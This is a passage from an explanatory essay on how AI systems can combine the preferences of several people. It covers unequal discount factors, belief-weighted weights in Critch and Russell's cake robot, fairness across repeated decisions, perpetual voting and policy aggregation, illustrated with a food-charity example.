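If the first member is indifferent between two plans, $D_1$ is zero and the equation requires $\gamma = \gamma_2$. Likewise, plans between which the second member is indifferent require $\gamma = \gamma_1$. The two members must therefore be equally patient, but unrestricted domain allows their patience to differ. In the example, the agent's discount factor would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9.

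According to Pitis, earlier work on merging objectives in machine learning assumed equal discount factors. The theorem also depends on a less obvious assumption, that what the group prefers in a given state doesn't depend on how it got there. Pitis drops this second assumption.

### The same problem in economics

Economists already knew of a similar difficulty. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share everything and add up their utilities. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. Offered 10 points today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both offers move one day later, they prefer to wait for the 15, because the totals become 13 for the 10 points and 13.35 for the 15.

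Jackson and Yariv proved that when members differ in patience, any rule that respects unanimous preferences and meets their definition of time consistency must follow a single member. They also showed that a group using a weighted sum of members' preferences always plans to be more patient than it is when the time comes to choose. This happens because impatient members give distant events almost no weight, so the most patient member dominates choices about the far future, while everyone influences choices about today. If members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group weights an event $t$ steps away by $1/(1+t)$, a formula that economists often use to describe individuals who procrastinate. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because votes on such plans can run in cycles.

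Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose for others whose discount factors differed. About three quarters showed the same bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% counted as time-consistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the experiment could not test whether people would keep to their plans, because nobody returned later to revise a choice.

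Their objection applies to the theorem too, because Jackson and Yariv's definition combines properties that don't always occur together. Time consistency, in Millner and Heal's sense, means that a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow. Time invariance means that the group applies the same preferences to the future whatever the date. Stationarity means that moving two options back by the same amount doesn't change the choice between them. Any two of these imply the third. A group whose members have unequal discount factors can't be stationary, as the example of Constantine and Patience shows, so it must also lack time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, so their group must be time-inconsistent. Millner and Heal instead drop time invariance and let the members' weights change with the date.

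### A reward that remembers

Pitis's repair works in the same way. After each step, the program multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor. In the example, both objectives start with a weight of 1. On the second day the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so a day of play counts for 0.25 and a day of work for 0.27, the same values the agent used when planning the day before. On the third day the values are 0.125 and 0.243. The agent therefore plays on the first day and works every day after that.

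The reward for playing now depends on the past as well as the present state, which is what "non-Markovian" means in Pitis's title. A program can account for the past by storing just one extra number for each member, the running product of that member's discount factors, whereas recording its whole history would soon use up its memory. If the discount factors never vary, a count of the days is enough. This method determines the ratio between the members' weights but not the group's overall discount factor. Pitis calls the choice of that factor a normative question and warns against accepting an answer merely because it seems to work.

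By the eleventh day, the weight on play is about 0.3% of the weight on work. If the two objectives belonged to two people, the impatient one would have almost no influence. Millner and Heal defend changing the weights in this way with an example. Twins named Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60 and receive equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who applied the original weights would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, and few people would think that fair. Changing the weights prevents this transfer, so Ada is held to the original division.

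This argument is persuasive for Ada, who has already enjoyed her money, but the formula depends on how much time has passed, not on what anyone has received. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.5, Ben's is 0.9, and a flood closes Ana's pantry for the first ten weeks. Her weight still drops to 0.3% of Ben's. In week one she may have cared very little about week eleven, but by week eleven she is as hungry as she was at the start and has received nothing.

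Dynamic consistency also lets the preferences of the first day govern every later one, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. That is a poor arrangement for a program that outlives the people who set it up, or whose users change their minds. Pitis's compromise is "historical discounting". At each step, the program mixes the weights it has inherited with the weights that members would have if the program were starting afresh:

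$$\text{new weight} = \eta \times \text{inherited weight} + (1-\eta) \times \text{fresh weight} .$$

The program keeps to its original plan forever when $\eta$ is 1, but when $\eta$ is 0 it follows only each day's preferences and the procrastination returns. Pitis tried values in between on an agent that gradually comes to want only occasional play.

| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value by the first day's standards |
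|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At 0.9, the first day's plan loses about 3% of its value, and the later agent gets the occasional day off that it has come to want. But the program is no longer strictly consistent. It will eventually depart from its original plan, and anyone who relied on that plan may be worse off. A family that moved house because the charity's schedule promised five years of deliveries to the far pantry could fairly complain if the schedule changed in year three. Someone also has to choose $\eta$, and the members will not all want the same value.

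### Generations, and a discount factor for everyone

The twins are a fixed pair, but the members of a group change over a century. *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) shows that this changes the mathematics. In its model, each person lives for one period and cares about later generations, but less about more distant ones. A planner has to choose for all of them using one constant discount factor.

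If the planner must agree with the living whenever they are unanimous, the earlier impossibility result applies again. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to two people with the same tastes, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. Their average weight on the next period is 0.7. Their average weight on the period after that is (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53, but a constant discount factor of 0.7 would require 0.49. The average matches a constant discount factor only if the planner gives one person all the weight.

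Feng and Ke ask the planner to defer only when everyone in the present and all future generations agrees. This gives future people standing, and it makes a constant factor possible, provided that the factor is high enough. To see why, suppose that person $i$'s tastes have a weight of $\lambda_i$ in the planner's view of the first period. In the second period, those tastes matter for two reasons: person $i$ already cares about that period, at a rate of $\delta_i$, and person $i$'s successor is alive then and has a positive weight $\omega_i$. If no two people's tastes overlap in a way that lets one stand in for another, the planner's factor $\delta$ must satisfy

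$$\lambda_i \delta = \lambda_i \delta_i + \omega_i$$

for every $i$, so it must be higher than the most patient person's discount factor. If everybody has the same tastes, it need only be higher than the least patient person's. Feng and Ke conclude that a discount rate near zero is defensible, such as the one the economist Nicholas Stern used in a well-known review of climate policy.

Future generations still don't get an equal say. Even at a discount factor of 0.99, the first 500 periods carry more than 99% of the total weight. Pitis calls a similar result a "finite prefix dictatorship" and also notes that, with infinitely many generations, no rule can both treat them all equally and always favour a change that helps somebody and harms nobody.

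A designer might prefer to avoid these problems by imposing one discount factor on everyone, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer do in their definition of alignment. Pitis points out that the impossibility would disappear if there were an "objective" time preference, though using it would mean replacing people's preferences with idealised ones. A compromise between the members' own factors can overrule all the members at once. For example, Constantine and Patience might both want to give up 13 points tomorrow to gain 4.1 today and 10 the day after tomorrow, but a system using a discount factor between theirs could reject the trade.

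| Discount factor | Today | Tomorrow | Day after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine, 0.5 | 4.1 | −6.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Patience, 0.8 | 4.1 | −10.4 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Planner, 0.65 | 4.1 | −8.45 | 4.225 | −0.125 |

Both people want the trade, but a planner whose discount factor is halfway between theirs refuses it. For any discount factor between theirs, there is a trade that both people want and the planner would refuse.

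Whether a common factor is legitimate depends on whose future people are discounting. A program has no good reason to correct how soon Ana eats her own share. When goods can be divided, a common factor is often unnecessary. Millner and Heal observe that a consistent planner could give each twin her share and let her spend it as she likes, and the charity could give each family a yearly allowance to draw on when it chose. But when the costs fall on people not yet born, the impatience of the living is hardly a private matter, and a publicly declared common factor looks much better. It also looks much better for tax rates, which can't be divided into shares for people to use at their own pace.

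### Betting on the colour of a cake

Discount factors and probabilities both multiply a utility by a number below one, discount factors because the outcome is distant and probabilities because it may not happen. So it's not surprising that differing beliefs cause similar trouble.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green, and Bob believes the reverse.

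If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob is 90% sure it is green, so he also expects 27. They are betting on the cake's color, and both expect to do better than they would by splitting it.

No robot with fixed weights will carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, then giving everything to Alice scores $30r$, splitting scores 20, and giving everything to Bob scores $30(1-r)$. Alice gets the whole cake if $r$ is above two thirds, Bob gets it if $r$ is below one third, and otherwise they share. The colour does not affect these choices. At exactly two thirds, the robot could use the colour to break the tie between sharing and giving Alice everything, but Bob would never get more than half.

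To find out what the robot should do instead, Critch and Russell look for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy gives one owner a higher expected utility without giving the other a lower one, when each judges by their own beliefs. Because the robot can also choose between policies at random, every such policy maximises a sum $w_1 E_1[U_1] + w_2 E_2[U_2]$ for some starting weights, where $E_1$ is an average over Alice's probabilities and $E_2$ is an average over Bob's. Each average is a sum over the things the robot might observe. Since the robot can choose a separate action $a$ for each observation $o$, it can maximise the sum one observation at a time. After seeing $o$, it should choose the action that maximises

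$$w_1 P_1(o) \, E_1[U_1 \mid o, a] + w_2 P_2(o) \, E_2[U_2 \mid o, a] .$$

Here $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to $o$ beforehand. The weight on each owner's utility is now the starting weight multiplied by the probability that owner gave to what happened. With equal starting weights and a red cake, Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. Giving Alice the cake scores 27, sharing it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If both had been only 60% sure of their predictions, giving it to Alice would have scored 18, and the robot would have split the cake whatever its colour.

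When Alice and Bob hold the same beliefs, $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are equal. They multiply both terms by the same number, which doesn't affect the choice, so the weights don't change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

The shift can become extreme over many decisions. Suppose Ana expects demand at the pantries to be high in 60% of weeks, Ben expects 50%, and Ana is right. After 100 typical weeks, her weight relative to Ben's is about 7.5 times what it was. After 500 weeks, a little under ten years, it is more than 23,000 times what it was, so the program gives almost no weight to Ben's need for food because his forecasts were slightly worse.

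Desai, Critch and Russell demonstrated this in a small simulated world in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. An agent moved across a grid for two principals who wanted it to reach different goals. The first principal believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that moves would fail 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent initially headed for the second principal's goal. After eight successes in a row, which the second principal would have given a probability of about 17%, it turned towards the first principal's goal. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had considered that impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

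### When people agree because they disagree

Alice and Bob both want the bet, but no single belief about the cake would justify it for both of them. Alice gains from it only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third, so at least one of them is making a mistake. Whatever the colour, their utilities add up to 30 instead of the 40 they would get by sharing. Mongin (2016, written in 1997) called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The Pareto principle is appealing because it seems that nobody can object to what everyone wants. This reasoning is much less convincing when people want the same thing only because they disagree about the facts.

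Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make the point with two men who agree to fight a duel, each because he expects to win. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, explain that an ordinary trade is different because tastes, unlike beliefs, can't be wrong. If two people swap apples for oranges because their tastes differ, both are better off. The paper proposes that a change should count as an improvement for everyone only if some shared belief would lead each person to want it, a test that the cake bet fails.

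Dropping the unrestricted Pareto principle also removes an impossibility. Mongin proved in the 1990s that when people differ in both tastes and beliefs, a group with one utility function and one set of probabilities generally can't respect every unanimous preference unless it copies one member. Critch and Russell's robot avoids this result because it has no beliefs separate from its owners' interests. It acts as if a coin toss had decided in advance whether the world works as Alice thinks or as Bob thinks, and only the utility of the one who is right counts. A red cake is evidence that Alice is right, so the robot, oddly, also treats it as a reason to serve her.

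Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require the group to respect a unanimous choice only when it doesn't rest on conflicting beliefs. The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the robot would put the chance of a red cake at 50% and split the cake. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) extends the approach to a group that keeps a set of averages instead of one. The robot would still split the cake, because splitting it has the higher total utility under every average in the set.

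*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that people can also hold the same belief for bad reasons. Suppose the road to the far pantry crosses two bridges. Ana knows that the first is open and gives the second an 80% chance of being open. Ben knows that the second is open and gives the first an 80% chance. Both therefore put the van's chance of getting through at 80%, and both would rather keep it at the depot unless the chance is above 90%. Because they agree about the journey, under the restricted principle the charity should keep the van there. If they had shared their information, they would have known that both bridges were open.

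Pitis has a related worry that Critch and Russell's robot may have information its owners lack. Suppose the baker has told the robot that the cake is red. If it lets Alice and Bob bet anyway, it helps Alice take Bob's half when it could have warned him. Pitis concludes that designers should try to reconcile people's probabilities before combining their preferences, but leaves open how.

Critch and Russell have a partial reply. Their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own. If the robot shared what it knew and they came to agree, they would have nothing left to bet on, and fixed weights would be right. So the theorem applies only to disagreements that remain after discussion. Some do remain, such as those between rival economic theories, but most people a public system serves have never discussed anything with each other.

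Their other reason is political. Critch wants to help rival countries share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build one each. A country confident in its own forecasts will prefer a system that rewards accurate forecasts, and that might be enough to secure an agreement. But the agreement may not last once the bet is settled. Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing principal could still expect at each step, and found that it dropped sharply once the agent changed course. They acknowledge that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation, and a country has more ways to do that than a simulated principal.

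These replies are good when the parties negotiate, understand the terms and can refuse them. Two companies that share a security system might reasonably accept a contract in which the better forecaster gains influence. But Ben never agreed to bet his groceries on a demand forecast, and a program that shifts its weights this way would make that bet for him.

A system that serves the public can give more credence to people whose predictions have been right without changing how much weight it gives to anyone's wishes. A patient who wrongly expected donor kidneys to be plentiful this year needs a transplant as much as one who predicted correctly. This approach means overriding some unanimous choices, as imposing a common discount factor does, but it is easier to justify because a false belief is a mistake, while impatience may not be.

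## How can a long run of decisions be fair to each person?

A program can give everybody the same fixed weight and still disappoint the same people every time. Suppose the food charity serves ten families for ten weeks. Six use the near pantry, four use the far one, and the van can visit only one pantry a week. A family gets 1 point for each week the van visits its pantry and 0 otherwise. Neither pantry closes and no family's preferences change, so the ten decisions are identical.

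If the van goes to the near pantry in $k$ of the weeks, six families end with $k$ points each and four end with $10-k$. The sum is $6k + 4(10-k) = 40 + 2k$, which is largest when $k$ is 10. The lowest total is largest when $k$ is 5 and everyone has 5 points. Nash welfare is the product $k^6(10-k)^4$. Its logarithm, $6\ln k + 4\ln(10-k)$, has slope $6/k - 4/(10-k)$, which is zero when $k$ is 6, so the product peaks there.

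| Weeks near | Weeks far | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 54 | 3 | 9.5 million |
| 6 | 4 | 52 | 4 | 11.9 million |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 9.8 million |

The utilitarian rule gives the majority all ten weeks because it counts one family's tenth delivery as much as another family's first. Under Nash welfare, each family in effect controls one week in ten, and families that want the same thing pool their weeks. Maximin ignores how many families want each option. If nine families used the near pantry and one the far pantry, maximin would still split the weeks equally, while Nash welfare would split them nine to one.

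Which answer is fair depends on what the group is deciding. Every family has to eat, so there is a good case for five weeks each. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) starts with five friends who have dinner together every week, three of whom prefer French food and two Indian. Choosing French for about 60% of the dinners and Indian for 40% seems about right in that case, and a lone dissenter among ten friends would have little claim to half the dinners.

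### Why fairness over time needs a record

The state is the same in all ten weeks, so a policy that assigns one pantry to each state will pick the same pantry every time. To split the weeks six to four, the program needs either a record of past deliveries or a random draw.

A weekly draw that gives the near pantry a 60% chance of each delivery produces the six-four split on average, but there is about a 17% chance that the far families get two deliveries or fewer in the ten weeks. A single draw at the start, with the same odds, could instead award all ten weeks to one pantry. Each family's expected number of deliveries would be the same as under the six-four split, but the families at the losing pantry would get none.

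*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) defines fairness in a way that separates these cases. It scores individual runs of decisions, then scores a policy by averaging the scores of the runs it could produce. If a run's score is the product of the families' totals, a fixed schedule of six and four gets 11.9 million, the weekly draw averages about 8.2 million, and the single draw gets 0. Multiplying the families' expected totals instead would give all three 11.9 million.

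A good average over runs can still include a few terrible ones, and each family lives through only one run. For kidneys, fairness in expectation may be the only option, because a patient who dies waiting cannot be compensated in a later round. A charity that makes weekly deliveries has little excuse for relying on luck, because it could keep a list of who has gone without and make it up to them later.

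Fairness also depends on when each person or group receives its share. Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways to ship 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then does the same for the second. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Both countries end with 40,000, but under the first plan the second country waits two months while its people fall ill. A designer therefore has to decide whether to check for fairness at the end, at regular intervals, after every decision, or whenever some condition is met, such as the delivery of another million doses.

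### Maximising the product as preferences change

Real decisions rarely repeat exactly. In *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer study a program that receives everyone's utilities for the available options in each round but has no information about later rounds. The program tries to maximise the product of people's total utilities over the whole run.

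Maximising the product of people's points separately in each round can leave everyone with less over time. Suppose two people face the same three options every week. The first gives them 3 and 0 points respectively, the second 0 and 3, and the third 1 each. The third has the highest product each week, but choosing it for ten weeks gives each person 10 points, whereas alternating between the first two gives each of them 15.

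Freeman and colleagues propose two methods that use each person's past total. Greedy picks the option that makes the product of everyone's totals largest after the current round. Proportional Fair, which engineers already used to share network capacity, divides each person's gain by their total so far and picks the option with the largest sum of these results. Suppose Ana has 1 point so far and Ben has 3. One option would give Ana 2 more points and Ben 3, and another would give Ana 3 and Ben 1. Greedy picks the first, because 3 × 6 = 18 is more than 4 × 4 = 16. Proportional Fair picks the second, because 3/1 + 1/3 is more than 2/1 + 3/3.

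Greedy is closer to the stated goal, but Proportional Fair has a better theoretical defence. Freeman and colleagues prove that any rule that meets four conditions must make the same choices as Proportional Fair. First, multiplying one person's utilities by a constant must not change the choice. Second, when everyone has the same total so far, the choice must stay the same if a person is replaced by several single-minded people, who each value only one option, with one such person for each point of utility. Third, if everyone is single-minded and has the same positive total, the option with the most supporters must win. Fourth, people who have received nothing yet must get priority. The proof rescales everyone's utilities to give them the same total, splits each person into single-minded people and counts the supporters of each option.

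The researchers tested both methods on twelve computer programs that competed for two boosts of electrical power over 497 rounds. A program's utility was the number of tasks it completed. Greedy and Proportional Fair each reached about 80% of the Nash welfare that a planner with perfect foresight could have achieved. Nash welfare is the product of all twelve programs' utilities, so this shortfall amounts to roughly 2% per program.

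An earlier version, *Fair Social Choice in Dynamic Settings* by Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer, includes a harder test, a simulation in which 10 of the 20 people had much more to gain in the first half of the run and the other 10 had more to gain in the second. Greedy and Proportional Fair got less than 30% of the best possible product, equivalent to a shortfall of at least 6% per person. The planner with foresight did better by favouring the first group until the midpoint and then switching. A charity that planned this way would leave half its families short for months based on a forecast, so it may be better to accept the lower score of the other two methods.

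### Perpetual voting

People often can't say how many points an option is worth to them. Under Lackner's perpetual voting rules, voters only say which options they approve of in each round. The rules track how often each voter has approved of the winner, and most give more weight to voters who have often been on the losing side.

Perpetual PAV, for example, gives a voter who has won $w$ times a weight of $1/(w+1)$. In the charity's case, the near pantry wins the first vote by 6 to 4. Each near family's weight then drops to $1/2$, so the far pantry wins the second vote by 4 to 3. After ten weeks, the near pantry has won six times and the far pantry four.

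Lackner compares eight rules on three conditions. First, if preferences never change and each voter approves of only one option, each group should win in proportion to its size. Second, decisions on which everyone agrees should not affect other decisions. Third, there should be a limit on how long any voter can go without a win.

| Rule | Voter's weight | Proportional | Unaffected by unanimous decisions | Limited losing streaks |
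|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Always 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual PAV | 1/(wins + 1) | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Reset | Rises by 1 after a loss, returns to 1 after a win | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Quota | Shortfall from the voter's fair share of wins | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | Rises by 1 each round, and winners share a cost equal to the number of voters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

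The second condition guards against padding the agenda with votes that nobody disputes. Suppose the charity first holds a hundred such votes. Under Perpetual PAV, every family then has a weight of 1/101, and another win hardly changes it. When the votes about the van begin, the near pantry wins the first 51 in a row. Under Perpetual Consensus, each unanimous decision subtracts 1 from every family's weight and adds 1 back, so the padding has no effect. The van goes to the near pantry, then far, near, far, near, and the pattern repeats.

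Lackner and Maly (2021) prove in *Perpetual Voting* that a simple rule, one whose weights depend only on a voter's number of wins or only on their number of losses, can meet at most one of the three conditions. They also warn against relying on the conditions alone. For example, if voters take turns as dictator, each group wins in proportion to its size in the simple case, and nobody waits longer than one full rotation. But in any round the dictator may choose something that everyone else rejects.

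No rule can give everyone a proportional share in every case. Suppose 1,024 voters face ten yes-or-no questions, and each wants a different one of the 1,024 possible lists of answers. Whatever the group decides, one voter wanted the opposite answer to every question and loses all ten times, even though half of the voters agreed with them each time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) therefore looks for rules that let a group with a given percentage of the voters control the same percentage of the decisions. It suggests that such rules could approximate the bargaining in Bostrom's parliament of moral theories.

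Lackner also ran 10,000 simulations of 20 rounds, with a group of 14 voters, a group of 6, and five new options each round. Perpetual Quota did best overall. For comparison, Lackner included a lottery that puts the voters in random order each round and lets each in turn narrow the options to those they approve of. This lottery is proportional in the long run, but over 20 rounds its outcomes can differ from the expected proportions, and it did worse than most of the rules that keep a record. Twenty rounds is a realistic length for many groups.

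These rules count every win the same, whether the decision was about biscuits or about closing a pantry. They also reward free-riding. A family living nearby that is sure the van is coming anyway can withhold its approval, so that it still gets the food but the win doesn't count against it in later decisions. Proportionality is also a poor aim when some voters want to harm others, and Lackner acknowledges that this may make the rules unsuitable for high-stakes politics.

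Because people miss rounds and new members join, a rule also has to protect newcomers without rewarding people for staying away. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes artificial delegates as a remedy. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) studies how far a rule can limit people's dissatisfaction when their later preferences are unknown.

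### How much should the system remember?

A list of past deliveries is easy to keep, but a program that learns its policy by trial and error has to learn what to do for every possible state of the list. *Remembering to Be Fair* proves that a finite memory is enough exactly when the measure of how each person has fared takes only finitely many values and a machine with finitely many internal states can compute it. A count of deliveries over ten weeks meets both conditions. A count that keeps growing while the program runs would fail the first condition only if the program ran forever, which no real program does.

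Alamdari and colleagues speed up learning by reusing experience. In one simulation, a shop has five customers and one fresh doughnut to give out per step. Giving a customer a doughnut has the same physical effect however the earlier ones were handed out, so after each step the program can also calculate the reward it would have received if they had been handed out differently. This method reached higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods. In a lending simulation, every method met a 10% profit target, and this one came closest to giving two groups equal numbers of loans.

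Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, argue for letting the record fade. At each step, the program multiplies a person's old total by a number below one, $\gamma_p$, and adds the new utility:

$$Z_i^t = \gamma_p Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t .$$

If nobody can gain more than $u_{\max}$ in one step, the total never exceeds $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$, however long the program runs. The program therefore only has to learn about a fixed range of totals.

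In the experiment, a program handed out two items at each step among ten recipients, two of whom usually had more to gain than the rest. A program with a complete record of past events learned to be fair in runs of up to 500 steps. In runs of 10,000 steps it did no better than a program with no record, while programs whose records faded over time still learned to be fair. A $\gamma_p$ of 0.99, which halves the weight of an event after about 69 steps, worked well for both maximin and Nash welfare.

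Kumar and Yeoh also give a moral reason to let old rounds fade. If Alice is alone for ten rounds and Bob then joins, a program that remembers every round equally may send Bob everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. That seems unfair to Alice, but the charity could fix it by starting Bob's account at the level of hers. Fading also reduces the claims of people who really were passed over. With weekly decisions and a $\gamma_p$ of 0.9, a week without food has less than half a per cent of its original weight a year later.

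The experiment is good evidence that learning programs have trouble with totals that keep growing, but weaker evidence that older decisions need to fade from the record. Kumar and Yeoh did not test records that can stay small without fading. In the lending simulation, for example, Alamdari and colleagues stored only how far one group was ahead of the other, and that gap stays small under a fair policy.

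### Combining whole policies

Another approach is to combine what people want the system to do across all circumstances. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) assumes that everyone faces the same Markov decision process but has their own reward function. A program can learn a person's reward function from their behaviour, but not its scale. If the program adds up the learned rewards, the arbitrary scale it used for each person affects whose wishes prevail, just as multiplying Ben's utilities by ten sent the van to his pantry.

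Rankings have no such scale, so people could rank the policies and use a voting rule. But the number of policies makes this hard. With 243 states and six actions, there are about $10^{189}$ ways to assign one action to each state.

Alamdari and colleagues replace the list of policies with a geometric shape. For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $d(s,a)$ be how often a policy takes that action in that state over the long run. These frequencies can't be negative, they add up to one, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Because all these conditions are linear, the possible sets of frequencies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. Each point in it corresponds to a policy, which may choose at random. Person $i$'s average reward is

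$$J_i = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, R_i(s,a) .$$

This is linear too, so the policies that a person likes less than a given one all lie on one side of a flat cut through the solid. The policy's rank is the share of the volume on that side. A rank of 0.8 means the person likes the policy better than 80% of all possible policies. Doubling the person's rewards doesn't move the cut, so the rank stays the same.

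The charity's ten identical weeks have one state and two actions, so the solid is a line from 0 to 1. Each point on the line is the share $x$ of weeks that go to the near pantry. A near family gives the policy a rank of $x$, and a far family gives it $1-x$.

- The Borda count picks the policy with the highest sum of ranks. Here the sum is $6x + 4(1-x)$, so the near pantry gets every week.
- The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin first proposed for ordinary elections, lets any x% of the people veto x% of the policies. A coalition with a share $v$ of the people blocks a policy if its members all prefer some set of policies that fills more than $1-v$ of the volume. The core contains the policies that no coalition blocks. The six near families block any $x$ below 0.6 and the four far families block any $x$ above it, so only the six-four split survives.
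- A policy is $q$-quantile fair if everyone gives it a rank of at least $q$. The policy with the largest possible $q$ splits the weeks equally, and everyone gives it a rank of 0.5.

These are the same three answers as under the utilitarian rule, Nash welfare and maximin. Volume provides a common scale, but the designer still has to choose which idea of fairness to use.

With a small allowance for error, the core is never empty. To find a policy in it, each of $n$ people in turn cuts away slightly less than $1/n$ of the original volume, starting with the policies they like least, and some policies always remain. For quantile fairness, some policy always has a rank of at least $1/e$, about 37%, for everyone, however many people there are. Any flat cut through the solid's centre of mass leaves at least that share of the volume on each side, so the centre of mass achieves this rank. No higher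 figure holds in general. The paper's example for this limit, in which each person wants a different action, fails because an equal split gives everyone a rank of at least 50% under the paper's own definition. The example works if each person instead wants to avoid a different action.

Some of the other rules are hard to compute. Plurality picks the policy that is the top choice of the most people. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding this policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They also prove that even getting close is hard. Finding an exact winner is also NP-hard when people approve only of policies ranked above some threshold higher than 7/8. The difficulty of computing the Borda count is an open question. The veto core and the best quantile-fair policy are much easier to compute, given good estimates of volume. In practice, standard optimisation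 software ran every voting rule in under ten minutes on a problem with 243 states and ten people.

That problem had five warehouses, each in a normal, risky or incident state. The program could inspect at most one at a time, and neglected warehouses tended to get worse. One version had five simulated people who each cared about a different warehouse, and the other had ten who each cared about a random selection. Each person's penalties had a randomly chosen scale. The table gives averages over ten random cases, with each person's result rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality, so lower is better, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean.

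| Rule | Gini, five people | Nash, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Maximin | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, rank of 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Best quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The rules based on volume clearly beat the two that used raw rewards, and the utilitarian rule almost ignored one person. But the researchers chose the scales at random, which builds in the assumption that a larger scale doesn't mean a stronger need. The comparison also leaves out the simple alternative of rescaling everyone's rewards before adding them. The best-quantile rule is designed to promote equality, so it has an advantage when the measure is inequality, but Borda did better than it on Nash welfare with ten people.

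A policy's point shows only how often the program chooses each option. A weekly draw that gives one option 60% odds therefore has the same point as a fixed schedule of six weeks for that option and four for the other, so the schedule can't rank higher under the rules. To make the actual outcomes fair, the program would still need a record of past decisions.

### Does volume measure anything?

A more basic objection is that the volume depends on how the designer describes the problem. Suppose the designer replaces the action "send the van to the far pantry" with two actions, one for each of two roads, and no family cares which road the van takes. The set of policies changes from a line to a triangle, and most policies in the triangle favour the far pantry. The share of the triangle in which the near pantry gets at most $x$ of the weeks is $1-(1-x)^2$. The near pantry's share of the weeks drops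 from 50% to 29% under the best quantile-fair policy and from 60% to 37% under the veto core, so the six near families lose more than two weeks in ten either way.

Ranks also leave out how strong one person's preferences are compared with another's, so they can't show that Farah needs the food more than Dina does. They do reflect how much each person cares about one outcome relative to another, because that determines the angle of the cut.

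The best reply is that the learned rewards never contained this information, so adding them up would rely on a hidden guess about it. The obvious substitute, rescaling each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1, also depends on the description. For the three families, adding an option that nobody would choose changed the result. In the case of the two roads, a designer can merge actions that have the same effects and publish the list of actions before anyone knows whom it favours.

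This is a good defence of volume for a system that only has data on people's choices. It doesn't fully answer the first objection, because two roads that differ by five minutes are not exact duplicates, and someone has to decide whether they count as one action or two. The charity still has little reason to use volume, since it can count the meals each family has missed.

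## How does the system find out what people want?

Every rule for combining preferences needs those preferences as input. The charity can count missed meals, but it can't measure how much a family dislikes lentils by counting, and a company that trains one chatbot for millions of users has even less it can count. Designers therefore ask people to judge examples and convert the answers into a number for the system to maximise. This conversion both measures people's preferences and combines them, often in a way nobody chose.

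### From a judgement to a number

Chatbot companies usually rely on pooled feedback, which merges many people's judgements into one training signal. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A judge reads a question with two possible answers and picks the better one. The company uses many such picks to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single score. It then trains the chatbot to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

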